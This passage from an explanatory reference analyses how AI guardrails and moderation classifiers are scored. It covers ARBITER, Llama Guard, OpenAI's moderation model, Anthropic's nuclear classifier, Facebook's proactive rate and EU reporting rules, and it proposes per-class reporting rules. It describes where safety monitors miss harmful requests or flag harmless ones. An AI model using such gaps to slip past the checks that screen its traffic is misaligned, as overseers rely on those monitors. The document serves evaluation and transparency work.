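Weapons flags with a precision of 0.4% can still be useful for human review. A flagged message is about 380 times as likely to be a weapons request as a message picked at random, and a review team could read the 780 messages flagged per million. But if the service closed accounts automatically, it would close the accounts of about 260 innocent users for every real offender. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to three in a million. By the rule of three, a developer would need to test a million harmless items without a false positive to show that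 rate.

Developers often change the mix deliberately when they collect training data. Markov and colleagues selected items that their current model scored as probably harmful or uncertain. Self-harm rose from 0.09% of a random sample to 1.85% of the selected one, and safe items fell from about 97% to 60%. Such selection is sensible for finding rare examples but gives poor estimates of precision. With a self-harm share of 1.85%, the invented classifier's precision on self-harm instructions would be 86% instead of 23%, even if the selected items were no harder to classify than the rest.

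### One guardrail on three test sets

One real example is ARBITER, a guardrail from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026). It was trained to write one argument that a prompt is safe and another that it is unsafe before deciding between them. These results are for the version trained on WildGuardMix. The harmful shares are calculated from the other columns.

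| Test set | Harmful share | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 86.3% | 6.2% | 91.6% | 88.9% |
| ToxicChat | 7% | 87.9% | 5.2% | 56.5% | 68.8% |
| AEGIS 2.0 | 54% | 92.2% | 38.5% | 73.7% | 81.9% |

ARBITER caught slightly more of the harmful prompts on ToxicChat than on WildGuardMix and flagged slightly fewer of the harmless ones, but its F1 was 20 points lower on ToxicChat. A reader of the paper's main results, which give only F1, would probably conclude that the guardrail performs badly on ToxicChat. The rates for harmful and harmless prompts, which show otherwise, are in an appendix.

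ARBITER flagged more than a third of the harmless prompts in AEGIS 2.0, yet its precision was higher there than on ToxicChat because harmful prompts were much more common. A guardrail's false positive rate also varies between tests. It depends on how closely the harmless items resemble harmful ones and on what the labelers counted as harmful, but not on how many harmless items there are. A company that wants to predict its own precision therefore needs a false positive rate measured on text like what its users write.

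A mostly harmful test can also make a large difference in false alarms look small. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts for testing jailbreak detection, ARBITER had an F1 of 97.6% and a rival, AprielGuard, had 96%. Their false positive rates were 7.6% and 31%. About 90% of the test prompts were harmful, so the false alarms barely affected precision. With the same recall and false positive rates, other mixes would give very different results:

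| Share of harmful prompts | ARBITER's precision | AprielGuard's precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the test) | 99% | 97% |
| 50% | 93% | 76% |
| 1% | 11% | 3% |

Islam and colleagues print the false positive rates next to the F1 scores, so a buyer can do this calculation.

### What a random classifier scores

AUPRC also depends on the test mix. A classifier that scores items at random flags a random sample of the test at any threshold, so its precision is, on average, the prevalence of the class. This holds at every recall level, so the area under the precision-recall curve also equals the prevalence, on average. That gives an AUPRC of about 0.30 for a class that makes up 30% of the test and about 0.01 for one that makes up 1%.

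The share of harmful items in the test set also affects the AUPRC of useful classifiers. For example, a classifier might have one threshold that catches 80% of harmful items with a 1% false positive rate, and another that catches all of them with a 20% false positive rate. Its AUPRC is 0.87 if 20% of the test items are harmful and 0.51 if 2% are. A developer could raise every AUPRC in a report by randomly deleting half of the harmless test items.

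The difference between 0.87 and 0.51 is larger than the gap between sexual content (0.950) and self-harm instructions (0.673) in OpenAI's 2026 table. Without class counts, outsiders can't tell how much of that gap comes from the test mix. The model may be much worse at detecting self-harm instructions, or that class may have been rarer in the test. The narrower classes may also score lower partly because they are rarer. In the earlier traffic sample, for instance, threatening hate was about a sixth as common as hate in general.

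When the rarer class has the higher score, the test mix can't explain the gap. Markov and colleagues tested models on a validation set from OpenAI's traffic. One model, after standard training on all their data, had an AUPRC of 0.851 on threatening hate and 0.453 on harassment, although harassment was about 18 times as common in the random traffic sample. If the validation set had a similar mix, harassment was harder for that model to detect.

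### Which items count as negatives

To score a classifier on a single class, developers also have to decide which items to use as negatives. Inan and colleagues used two methods for the first Llama Guard. In "1-vs-all", they treated every item outside the class as a negative, including items with other kinds of harm. In "1-vs-benign", they used only harmless items as negatives and dropped items with other kinds of harm.

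Suppose the invented classifier also flagged 20 of the other 990 harmful items as weapons instructions. Under 1-vs-all, three of its 30 weapons flags would be right, for a precision of 10%. Under 1-vs-benign, the test would exclude those 20 items, so three of the remaining 10 flags would be right, for a precision of 30%.

Inan and colleagues warn that 1-vs-benign "can produce optimistic results" because it may remove the hardest negatives. When the class is illegal guns, for example, it removes requests for help with a robbery, which are easier to mistake for gun requests than recipes are. Removing negatives also makes the class a larger share of the test, which raises the AUPRC of even a random classifier.

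Meta used the more lenient method only for its competitors' moderation services, those of OpenAI and Google, because there was no obvious way to decide which of the services' scores should count for a class such as illegal weapons. Llama Guard still scored higher in every class.

The table compares the AUPRCs on prompts with the chance level under each method. The chance levels are calculated from the class counts for the whole dataset. The test set was a random quarter of that dataset, so its class proportions should be similar.

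| Class | Chance, 1-vs-all | Llama Guard | Chance, 1-vs-benign | OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning | 0.280 | 0.927 | 0.351 | 0.596 |
| Violence and hate | 0.125 | 0.857 | 0.195 | 0.666 |
| Controlled substances | 0.040 | 0.944 | 0.073 | 0.085 |
| Sexual content | 0.020 | 0.692 | 0.038 | 0.231 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 0.012 | 0.798 | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Self-harm | 0.006 | 0.842 | 0.012 | 0.417 |

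OpenAI's service had no class for controlled substances or illegal weapons, and it did little better than chance on both. It scored 0.596 on criminal planning and 0.417 on self-harm, but a random classifier would have scored 0.351 on criminal planning and almost nothing on self-harm. In both classes, the service covered roughly 40% of the distance between chance and a perfect score.

Neither method reproduces real traffic. Almost half of the prompts in Meta's dataset are harmful, compared with about 3% of the items in OpenAI's traffic sample. Mistaking one harm for another therefore affects the score far more under 1-vs-all than it would in real use, and does not affect it at all under 1-vs-benign. A company that sends each kind of harm to a different team should still prefer 1-vs-all, because those mistakes would send cases to the wrong team.

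### Tests with nothing harmless in them

Some test sets, including the HarmBench prompts and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only harmful items. A safe-or-unsafe classifier can't raise a false alarm on them, so its precision is 100% as long as it flags anything. F1 then depends only on recall, *R*:

F1 = 2*R* / (1 + *R*), and therefore *R* = F1 / (2 − F1)

If a test set contains only harmful items, a classifier can't produce false positives. A filter that blocks every message therefore gets a perfect F1, and a classifier that catches 43% of the items gets an F1 of about 60%. On such a test set, F1 is higher than recall unless the classifier catches everything or nothing, and the gap peaks at 17 percentage points, when recall is about 41%.

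F1 and recall are closer when scores are high, but F1 still makes differences in misses look smaller. On SimpleSafetyTests, Qwen Guard had an F1 of 99.5% in strict mode and 97.4% in loose mode. These scores are only about two points apart, but they mean it missed about 1% of the prompts in strict mode and 5% in loose mode. At the low end, OpenAI's older moderation service had an F1 of 9.6% on HarmBench in the WildGuard paper's tests, which means it caught about 5% of the prompts.

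Test sets that contain only harmful prompts also affect averages. They make up two of the seven benchmarks in the Qwen team's average for English prompts. False alarms can't lower the score on either one, and strict mode scored higher than loose mode on both.

F1 scores for individual harm categories can have the same problem even if the full test set includes harmless items. Harmless prompts often have no harm category, so a developer who splits the test set by category may leave them all out. This probably happened with ARBITER. Islam and colleagues list an F1 for each of 14 categories of WildGuardMix, ranging from 86.57% to 100%, and conclude that the guardrail performs consistently across them. They don't explain how they treated harmless prompts.

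Two findings suggest that the category scores left out the harmless prompts. First, the F1 is 100% for both defamation and toxic language, although ARBITER flagged 6.2% of the harmless prompts in the full test. If those false alarms had counted in every category, no category could have reached 100%. Second, the 14 category scores average 93.4%, well above the overall F1 of 88.9%. Converted to recall with the formula above, they average 88%, close to the overall recall of 86.3%. The harmless prompts may instead have had categories, with no false alarms in those two, but that would not explain the high average.

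| Category | Published F1 | Recall if there were no harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language and hate speech | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 98.9% | 97.9% |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Sexual content | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Stereotypes and discrimination | 86.6% | 76.3% |

If this reading is right, ARBITER caught at least 97% of the prompts in six categories but no more than 82% in seven others. It missed almost one in four prompts about stereotypes and discrimination, which a reader wouldn't expect from an F1 of 86.6%.

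### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that detects conversations about developing nuclear weapons, built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. NNSA staff had spent a year probing Claude models for nuclear risks. They gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from harmless discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic tested the classifier on synthetic prompts to protect classified information and users' privacy.

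Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier identified 94.8% of nuclear weapons queries and had no false positives. Anthropic describes the test as "hundreds" of prompts, and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. With about 73% of the prompts harmful, as the published rates imply, a test of 300 gives these approximate denominators:

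| Published figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 94.8% detection | Harmful prompts that the classifier flagged | About 219 harmful prompts |
| No false positives | Harmless prompts that the classifier flagged | About 81 harmless prompts |
| 96.2% accuracy | Prompts that the classifier labeled correctly | All 300 prompts |

The detection rate has a 95% interval of about 91% to 97%, so the classifier was clearly good at recognizing prompts like these. The evidence on false positives is weaker, because getting 81 harmless prompts right is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3.6%.

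That 3.6% is better applied to harmless conversations about nuclear subjects than to all of Claude's traffic, because a request for a cake recipe is much easier to classify than a question about uranium enrichment. If one in 1,000 conversations is about a nuclear subject and one in 100 of those is concerning, a million conversations would include ten concerning ones and 990 harmless ones on nuclear subjects. The classifier would catch nine or ten of the concerning conversations and wrongly flag between 0 and 36 of the harmless ones, so its precision could be anywhere from about 21% to 100%. If only one in 10,000 nuclear conversations were concerning, the lower end of that range would be below 1%.

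The accuracy figure also depends on the mix. A classifier that flagged every prompt in the test would have been 73% accurate. In real traffic, one that never flagged anything would be almost 100% accurate.

Anthropic took the test results to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. But when the company ran it on part of Claude's traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons, which were in the news because of events in the Middle East. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that real conversations fall into gray areas that synthetic data rarely captures, but its announcement doesn't give the number of flags or the share that were wrong.

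The announcement also reports that the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This shows that the classifier can work outside the original test, though only on prompts written to look dangerous. It doesn't give a detection rate for real misuse. To estimate that, Anthropic would also have to look for concerning conversations among those the classifier had not flagged.

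Later field data is scarce. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its introduction lists seven areas of harm, including biological misuse and conventional weapons but not nuclear weapons. The report presents selected notable cases, so the omission doesn't show that there was no nuclear misuse, or that the classifier missed any. Anthropic does not appear to have published detection or false alarm rates from real traffic.

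The partnership's future also became uncertain in early 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* reported that the Department of Energy was reviewing its contracts with the company.

Anthropic reported that a 2026 update to its biology classifier reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by 85%. That percentage is based on all such switches, including justified ones. If there had been 1,000 switches before the update, about 150 would remain, but the figure doesn't show how many of the other 850 had been false alarms. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but didn't report its recall.

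### Facebook's proactive rate

An older dispute over hate speech on Facebook shows how far apart two percentages about the same system can be. In 2021, the company's public enforcement reports gave a "proactive rate" of about 97% for hate speech. This was the share of the hate speech Facebook acted on that it had found before any user reported it:

proactive rate = items acted on that Facebook found first / all items acted on

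Hate speech that neither Facebook nor its users caught is missing from both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction. In October 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents in which employees estimated the share of hate speech on the platform that the company removed. One estimate was as low as 3% to 5%.

Facebook's 97% proactive rate and the internal estimates that it removed at most 5% of hate speech can both be true. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, of which it found 39 before anyone reported them. Its proactive rate is 97.5%, but it has removed only 4% of the hate speech. If users stopped reporting posts, the proactive rate would rise to 100% without the classifier finding anything more. A reader who mistook 97% for recall would believe that about three in 100 hateful posts stayed up, when at least 95 did, according to the internal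 estimates.

Facebook replied that removals were the wrong measure and that people should look at prevalence, which it defined as the share of content views that were of hate speech. It put prevalence at about five views in every 10,000 and said it had fallen by almost half in three quarters. Prevalence is a better guide than removals to what an average user sees, and it can fall without more removals if Facebook shows suspect posts to fewer people. But its denominator is all views on the platform, nearly all of them harmless, so prevalence can be very low even if the classifier misses most hate speech.

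## Laws and standards on reporting classifier accuracy

Large platforms in the European Union now have less choice over which figures to publish than Facebook had in the dispute over hate speech. Since early 2026, they have had to publish accuracy, precision and recall for their automated moderation. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first results from eight platforms, including a recall of 52% for Facebook.

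These rules call for results by language and by classifier, but not by class of harm, and they don't apply to companies that only supply guardrails to others. A guardrail's developers would not have had to publish its recall on self-harm or weapons under these rules, the EU's AI Act, the UK's online safety rules or the main voluntary standards.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms and other services that carry users' content. Article 15 requires these services to report on their moderation once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of any automated tools. Small firms are exempt. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months, and Article 42 requires them to break the indicators down by the EU's 24 official languages.

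The Act doesn't define accuracy. A platform could report the share of its automated removals that were correct, which leaves out the harmful posts it missed. It could also report the share of all posts that it handled correctly, which would be close to 100% on any platform where most posts are harmless. TikTok (2025) announced an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, which could be either measure.

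Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute and former data scientist at Canva, calls the information published under this provision "essentially meaningless" in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Davy wants platforms to publish precision, which shows how often they restrict legitimate speech, and recall, which shows how well they protect users. Outside experts commissioned by Facebook recommended the same in 2019. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such metrics, although it already used them internally.

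*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets the templates for these reports, which now have rows for accuracy, precision and recall. It covers data from July 2025 onward. Davy's objection that the regulation leaves the metrics undefined still applies, because the text doesn't specify how a platform should draw its sample, who should label it or what threshold to use. Platforms have to describe their method in words instead.

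The instructions require platforms to report the three metrics "for automatically removed content", a phrase that is especially hard to apply because a classifier's misses are items it did not remove. Among removed items, recall is always 100% and accuracy equals precision. To report a meaningful recall, a platform must search the content it left up for violations, but the regulation doesn't specify where or how thoroughly.

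The instructions for the accuracy section also have no column for category of illegal content, although other parts of the template require platforms to sort notices and their own moderation measures by category. The instructions require separate rows for each type of moderation system, "e.g. per classifier", and allow separate rows for images, audio, video and text.

The amount of detail in a platform's report therefore depends on how it built its system. If a platform used the invented classifier from the earlier sections, it could report one row with 98.4% accuracy and 92.2% precision and recall. If it used a separate classifier for each of the four harms, it would have to report four rows, one of which would show the 30% recall on weapons instructions.

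The language breakdown can reveal failures that English results don't show, but only in the EU's official languages. It would not show WildGuard's sharp drop in performance in Arabic, for example. Platforms also exclude items from the language figures if the violation is only in the images, so a classifier for violent photographs may have no results by language.

The written part of the template also requires platforms to describe the settings of their automated tools and give a measure of users' exposure to violating content, such as its share of all views, the figure Facebook preferred in 2021. Platforms should also describe, "where possible", how accuracy varies between groups such as "demographic categories or types of products". A platform could use this field to report the class of harm its tools detect least accurately, but it can comply without doing so.

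### The first harmonized reports

The first reports to use the new templates appeared in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. The table shows the overall figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected. The "violating share" column is calculated from the other three figures. YouTube supplied ranges instead of single values, so its row is approximate.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Violating share implied | Breakdown |
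|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3–11% | 22 languages |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 63–86% | None |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible | By country |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% | By country |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% | 7 languages |
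| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% | By country |
| YouTube ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | About 60% | By country |

The calculation works because the three metrics constrain one another. For every violating item, a classifier with recall *R* and precision *P* makes 1 − *R* misses and *R*/*P* − *R* false alarms on average. Accuracy *A* gives the total error rate, 1 − *A*. If all three figures describe the same set of items, then

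share of violating items = (1 − *A*) / (1 − 2*R* + *R*/*P*)

The results suggest the platforms measured accuracy on very different kinds of samples. In Facebook's sample, at most about one item in 100 was in violation, which is plausible for ordinary posts. In TikTok's, about 96 in 100 were, so it seems to consist almost entirely of content that somebody had already found to be in violation or that the system had removed.

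This makes the accuracy column useless for comparing platforms. Suppose 1,000 of a million Facebook posts break the rules. With a recall of 52% and a precision of 96%, the system catches 520 of them, misses 480 and wrongly flags about 22 other posts. Those 502 errors in a million decisions give an accuracy of 99.95%, which rounds to 100%. Facebook and Instagram rank first on accuracy, but only YouTube's recall for user content is lower than theirs.

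Recall isn't comparable either, because it depends on how each platform looked for the violations it had missed. Social Media Today reported that TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review, the same figure as TikTok's recall in the table. If "all violating content" means only the content TikTok found, this recall has the same flaw as Facebook's old proactive rate. Facebook's 52% may come from a more thorough search, so its system could be better despite the lower figure.

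TikTok defines an error more clearly for precision, reporting that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct". Its reported accuracy fell from 99.2% in the previous half-year to 91.8%. The new templates took effect between the two reports, so a change of method more likely explains the drop than a sudden decline in the system.

YouTube's figures for user content are the strangest. About 1.1% of the items in its calculation were violating, so a system that never removed anything would have an accuracy of about 98.9%, the same as YouTube's. The recall of 0.15% is very unlikely to be the share of violations that YouTube acts on. The company reported taking about 30 million moderation measures on its own initiative in those six months, and if these covered only 0.15% of violations, there would have been about 20 billion violations. YouTube may have counted only removals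 without human involvement, so that a video flagged by a classifier and taken down by a reviewer would count as a miss.

Snapchat reported 94% precision, 95% recall and 84% accuracy, but these figures can't all come from the same set of items. With that precision and recall, accuracy would be at least about 89%, even if the sample contained no harmless items that the system correctly left alone. The figures may be averages over several systems or countries, or come from separate samples.

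Compliance with the language rule was also poor. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of content, so it used countries as a proxy. This is a weak substitute because figures for Belgium would mix Dutch, French and German. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn, listing it among the platforms that reported by language in one passage and by country in another.

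Outsiders can't check the accuracy figures, but they can check some of the other numbers against a public database, because platforms must also send the Commission a record of each moderation decision. Facebook's report lists 172 million measures that Facebook took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, reasonably close to the 184 million in the database. LinkedIn's report lists 4 million, while the database has 150,000. Discrepancies of that size are a reason not to accept self-reported figures without an audit, though they don't show that LinkedIn's accuracy figures are wrong.

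Even so, the templates have improved reporting. Facebook disclosed a recall of 52%, an unflattering figure it had little reason to volunteer, and Trujillo and colleagues gave its report one of the three highest quality scores. Readers can also find contradictions like Snapchat's only because the platforms had to publish three metrics instead of one.

### Where chatbots fit in

The DSA's reporting rules cover moderation of user-provided content, so they suit a social network better than a chatbot. Microsoft's *Bing EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* for the first half of 2026 describes classifiers that screen searches and prompts for material such as self-harm, violence and hateful content. Microsoft tracks their precision, recall, error rate, and how often they block too much or too little, but the report gives no values for any of these measures.

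Microsoft argues that Bing's search and AI features generally don't carry out "content moderation" as the Act defines it, because users don't provide the content and Bing doesn't host it, but says it described the classifiers anyway. The argument is less convincing for input guards than for output guards, because users provide the prompts.

According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only some features of Claude.ai fall within the Act. The overview describes classifiers that each look for a specific type of harm during a conversation. If the per-classifier rule applied to all of them, the result would be close to a per-class report. Anthropic notes that the templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai and that it filled them in as far as was applicable and practicable.

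ChatGPT will be the largest test of these boundaries. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, and the additional duties apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has about 159 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The duties include audits, risk assessments and transparency reports.

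OpenAI's first report under the stricter rules is due within six months of the designation, the deadline given in the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. The report should include accuracy by language for any automated moderation the Act covers. It is unsettled whether that includes a classifier that screens a conversation with no web search. If one model with 13 classes did all the screening, as OpenAI's moderation model could, the report might need only a single row of results.

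Davy sees two other ways to get better figures from the largest services. Regulators could expect these services to back claims of effective moderation with precision and recall in their yearly risk assessments, and approved researchers can request internal data under Article 40. Either route could produce per-class results, but so far the risk and audit reports rarely include such metrics.

### The AI Act and Ofcom

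Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is separate from Article 15 of the DSA, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Their providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, but not screening a chatbot's messages or a forum's posts.

A guardrail might come under these rules as a safety component of a regulated product, for instance if it controlled what a talking toy could tell a child. Even then, the provider would choose the relevant metrics. The Act calls for performance on specific groups of people where appropriate, but it doesn't call for a breakdown by type of harm. The instructions go to the businesses that deploy the system, and the provider need not publish them.

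The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products. The rules don't cover an ordinary chatbot guardrail under either timetable.

Separate provisions require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to document this work for regulators. A developer that relies on a guardrail to reduce these risks has good reason to test it on weapons requests, but the provisions don't require the developer to publish the guardrail's recall for each class.

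Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act. Its codes of practice recommend that certain services scan images for known child sexual abuse material, using settings that balance precision and recall. The codes list factors for providers to consider when choosing these settings, including the severity of the harm and the share of detections that are false. This is sound advice for any critical class, though image matching differs from classification because it looks for copies of known pictures.

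Ofcom can also require a service to use accredited technology to find terrorism or child sexual abuse content. Accredited technology has to meet minimum standards of accuracy, and Ofcom consulted on proposals for these standards in December 2024. This approach addresses individual harms directly, since a high score on harassment would not help a tool for detecting terrorism content gain accreditation. However, accreditation is meant to establish which tools are good enough to impose on a service, so a buyer of a different guardrail would learn nothing from it.

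### Voluntary standards

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, describes how to measure and compare the performance of machine learning classifiers. It covers the metrics used in this reference, including precision, recall, F1 and the micro, macro and weighted averages, as well as statistical tests for deciding whether one classifier is really better than another. A planned successor also covers tasks such as regression and recommendation.

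A developer who followed the specification would be less likely to publish a "macro F1" without defining it. But the specification is general and lists no harms, so it doesn't specify which classes are critical. It is also binding only if a law or contract refers to it. A school or public agency could cite the specification in a tender and list the classes it wants results for.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed that developers publish a short document with every trained model, covering its intended uses, test data, metrics and limitations. The document would give results broken down by relevant factors, along with decision thresholds and, where possible, confidence intervals. The paper's two worked examples were a classifier for toxic comments and a detector of smiling faces.

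"Model Cards for Model Reporting" focuses mainly on unequal treatment of people. Its example card for a toxicity classifier shows how well the classifier handled comments that mention different identity groups, because an earlier version had tended to treat words such as "gay" as toxic in themselves. A classifier could pass that check and still miss most threats. The reasons for reporting results by identity group also apply to harm classes, but the paper doesn't specifically require results for each class the model predicts.

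Model cards have since become routine, but some, including Meta's and NVIDIA's, give few or no results by class. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a model card includes detailed per-class results.

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, first released in full in December 2024, gives a chatbot an overall grade and a grade for each of 12 hazards, on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent". Most of the grades compare the chatbot's rate of unsafe answers with that of reference models. "Very good", for example, means less than half the reference rate. The hazard grades show when a chatbot does well overall but badly on a particular hazard, such as indiscriminate weapons.

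AILuminate grades a chatbot's answers, not a classifier's outputs, so a chatbot with a poor guardrail can earn a high grade if its underlying model refuses most dangerous requests on its own. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often a guardrail blocks harmless messages. Still, it shows that an industry group can agree on a list of hazards and publish a result for each, including the most sensitive ones, without releasing all of its test prompts.

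### Would any of them have applied to a guardrail?

| Instrument | Who it binds | Breakdown | Metrics | Intervals or thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 15 | Online intermediaries, except small firms | None specified | "Accuracy" and error rate, undefined | Not required |
| DSA, Article 42 | Very large platforms and search engines | Official EU language | As in Article 15 | Not required |
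| Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 | Services that report under the DSA | Classifier; medium is optional | Accuracy, precision, recall | Settings and method described in words |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | None by harm class | Provider's choice | Not specified |
| Ofcom's codes | Certain online services in the UK | One type of content | Balance of precision and recall | Guidance on settings, no publication |
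| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | Depends on the metric | Wide range, with averages defined | Statistical tests described |
| Model cards | Nobody | Relevant factors, mainly groups of people | Developer's choice | Thresholds, and intervals where possible |
| AILuminate | Nobody | 12 hazards | Grade for unsafe answers | Fixed grade boundaries |

Meta has to report under the DSA as the operator of Facebook and Instagram, but releasing Llama Guard 3 does not trigger that duty, because publishing a model for others to download is not moderation of Meta's users' posts. A large forum that used the model to remove posts automatically would have to report on it, while a small forum would not have to report at all. The large forum could report a single row covering all 14 classes, based on its own sample, and the result would appear months after it had chosen the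 model.

These laws and standards also did not require OpenAI to publish the per-class scores it released for its moderation model in 2026, so customers who wanted the scores earlier had no rule to cite. They could have made such scores a condition of a contract with a paid supplier, but small customers have little bargaining power with the provider of a free service.

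## A proposed reporting standard and the objections to it

Because no law or standard makes a guardrail's developers publish its recall on self-harm or weapons, the case for doing so has to stand on its own. It has five premises:

1. Readers use a headline figure to decide whether a classifier covers a class they care about.
2. The headline figure does not settle that question.
3. The developers have the results for each class.
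4. Publishing those results is cheap.
5. Developers of a safety product should publish information that buyers need and can't easily get for themselves, provided that doing so is cheap and does no greater harm.

If all five hold, developers should publish their class results.

### Testing the premises

The evidence that readers rely on headline figures is indirect. Opitz counted other researchers' citations of the eight best systems in the 2017 tweet contest. The two joint winners had 555 and 271, and none of the other six had more than 30, although all eight scores were within four points of each other. Opitz treats this as grounds for speculation only, and buyers of guardrails may be more careful than researchers looking for a paper to cite. A large company can run its own test before it buys, so the assumption that readers rely on headline figures is safest for small buyers, such as a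 school that has no labeled weapons requests and nobody to write them.

There is much stronger evidence that a headline figure isn't enough to show how well a classifier handles each class. *HazardAuditor* (2026) describes a guard for AI agents that operate computers. On 6,400 queries, half of them unsafe, the guard had a macro F1 of 88.9%. It caught 96.5% of the unsafe queries about malicious code but only 43.0% of those about resource abuse. The paper gives all these figures, but a buyer who saw only the 88.9% could easily assume that the guard handled both classes well.

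A headline figure is sometimes enough for a common class. If every harmful item has exactly one class, a class can't have more misses than the whole test, so

class recall ≥ 1 − total misses / support of the class

The invented classifier missed 78 of 1,000 harmful items. A buyer who knew only that and the class sizes could work out that recall was at least 90% on harassment and at least 48% on sexual content. The formula gives no minimum above zero for self-harm (40 items) or weapons instructions (10 items), because all 50 of those items could be among the 78 misses.

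Developers often have the per-class results already. OpenAI, for instance, had the scores in its 2026 table for 20 months before it published them. But some test sets have only the labels "safe" and "unsafe", and a model that applies its users' own policies has no fixed list of classes. Realistic examples of child sexual abuse or weapons instructions are also hard to obtain safely and lawfully. Developers who don't have a result can still report that it is missing.

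If the test items already have class labels, a developer can group the results by class with a few lines of code. Collecting and labeling 300 realistic weapons requests, however, is expensive. Publishing the results also carries a commercial risk, because a competitor can quote the worst row of the table, and a developer who publishes a weak class may look worse than a rival who publishes nothing. This is a reason for a common standard, which would require the rival to publish its weak classes too.

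The last premise is a value judgment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) argues for openness about AI safety tests partly by citing scandals in other industries, such as Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and Merck's handling of data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx. By the paper's account, those companies acted deliberately, whereas a missing row in a guardrail's results may have an innocent explanation. A better reason is that the developers claim the product protects people, while the buyer and the buyer's users suffer if it doesn't.

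### Existing checklists

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues revised after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

Many of the criteria would suit classifiers too. They cover the number of test items, the exact model version, the uncertainty of the results, and whether the developers decided how to interpret a score before or after the test. All of this has to be in one document, so readers don't have to search for it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

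STREAM has no criteria for harm classes, false positives or decision thresholds, because it covers model capabilities rather than filters. Its criteria also assess only the reporting, so a report can earn full marks for clearly describing a bad test. A complete form for a classifier could likewise describe a bad classifier.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM checklist to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published before STREAM existed. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were each fully satisfied by at least one report, and another eight were only partly satisfied at best. No report met the other seven.

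Reporting differed even on the same virology test. Google's report gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while the other two reports gave human scores but no intervals. OpenAI used a version with one right answer per question, on which its o3 and o1 models tied at 59%. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's figures were correct but did not show this improvement in a potentially dangerous ability.

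Reed and colleagues conclude that developers could improve their reports by copying each other's best practices. The same is true of reports on classifiers. The Iris paper has counts for every class it tested, Waibl and colleagues give a 95% interval for every rate on their leaderboard, and OpenAI lists a score for each of its 13 classes.

### Eight rules for reporting on a classifier

1. **Publish a row for every class in the advertised taxonomy.** Each row should give the support, the number caught, the recall and the false positive rate, with a 95% interval for both rates. The report should also state whether "caught" means flagged under any class or under the right one. At the 5% false positive limit, Iris flagged 84 of the 110 harmful requests about illegal activities, but only 73 under that class.

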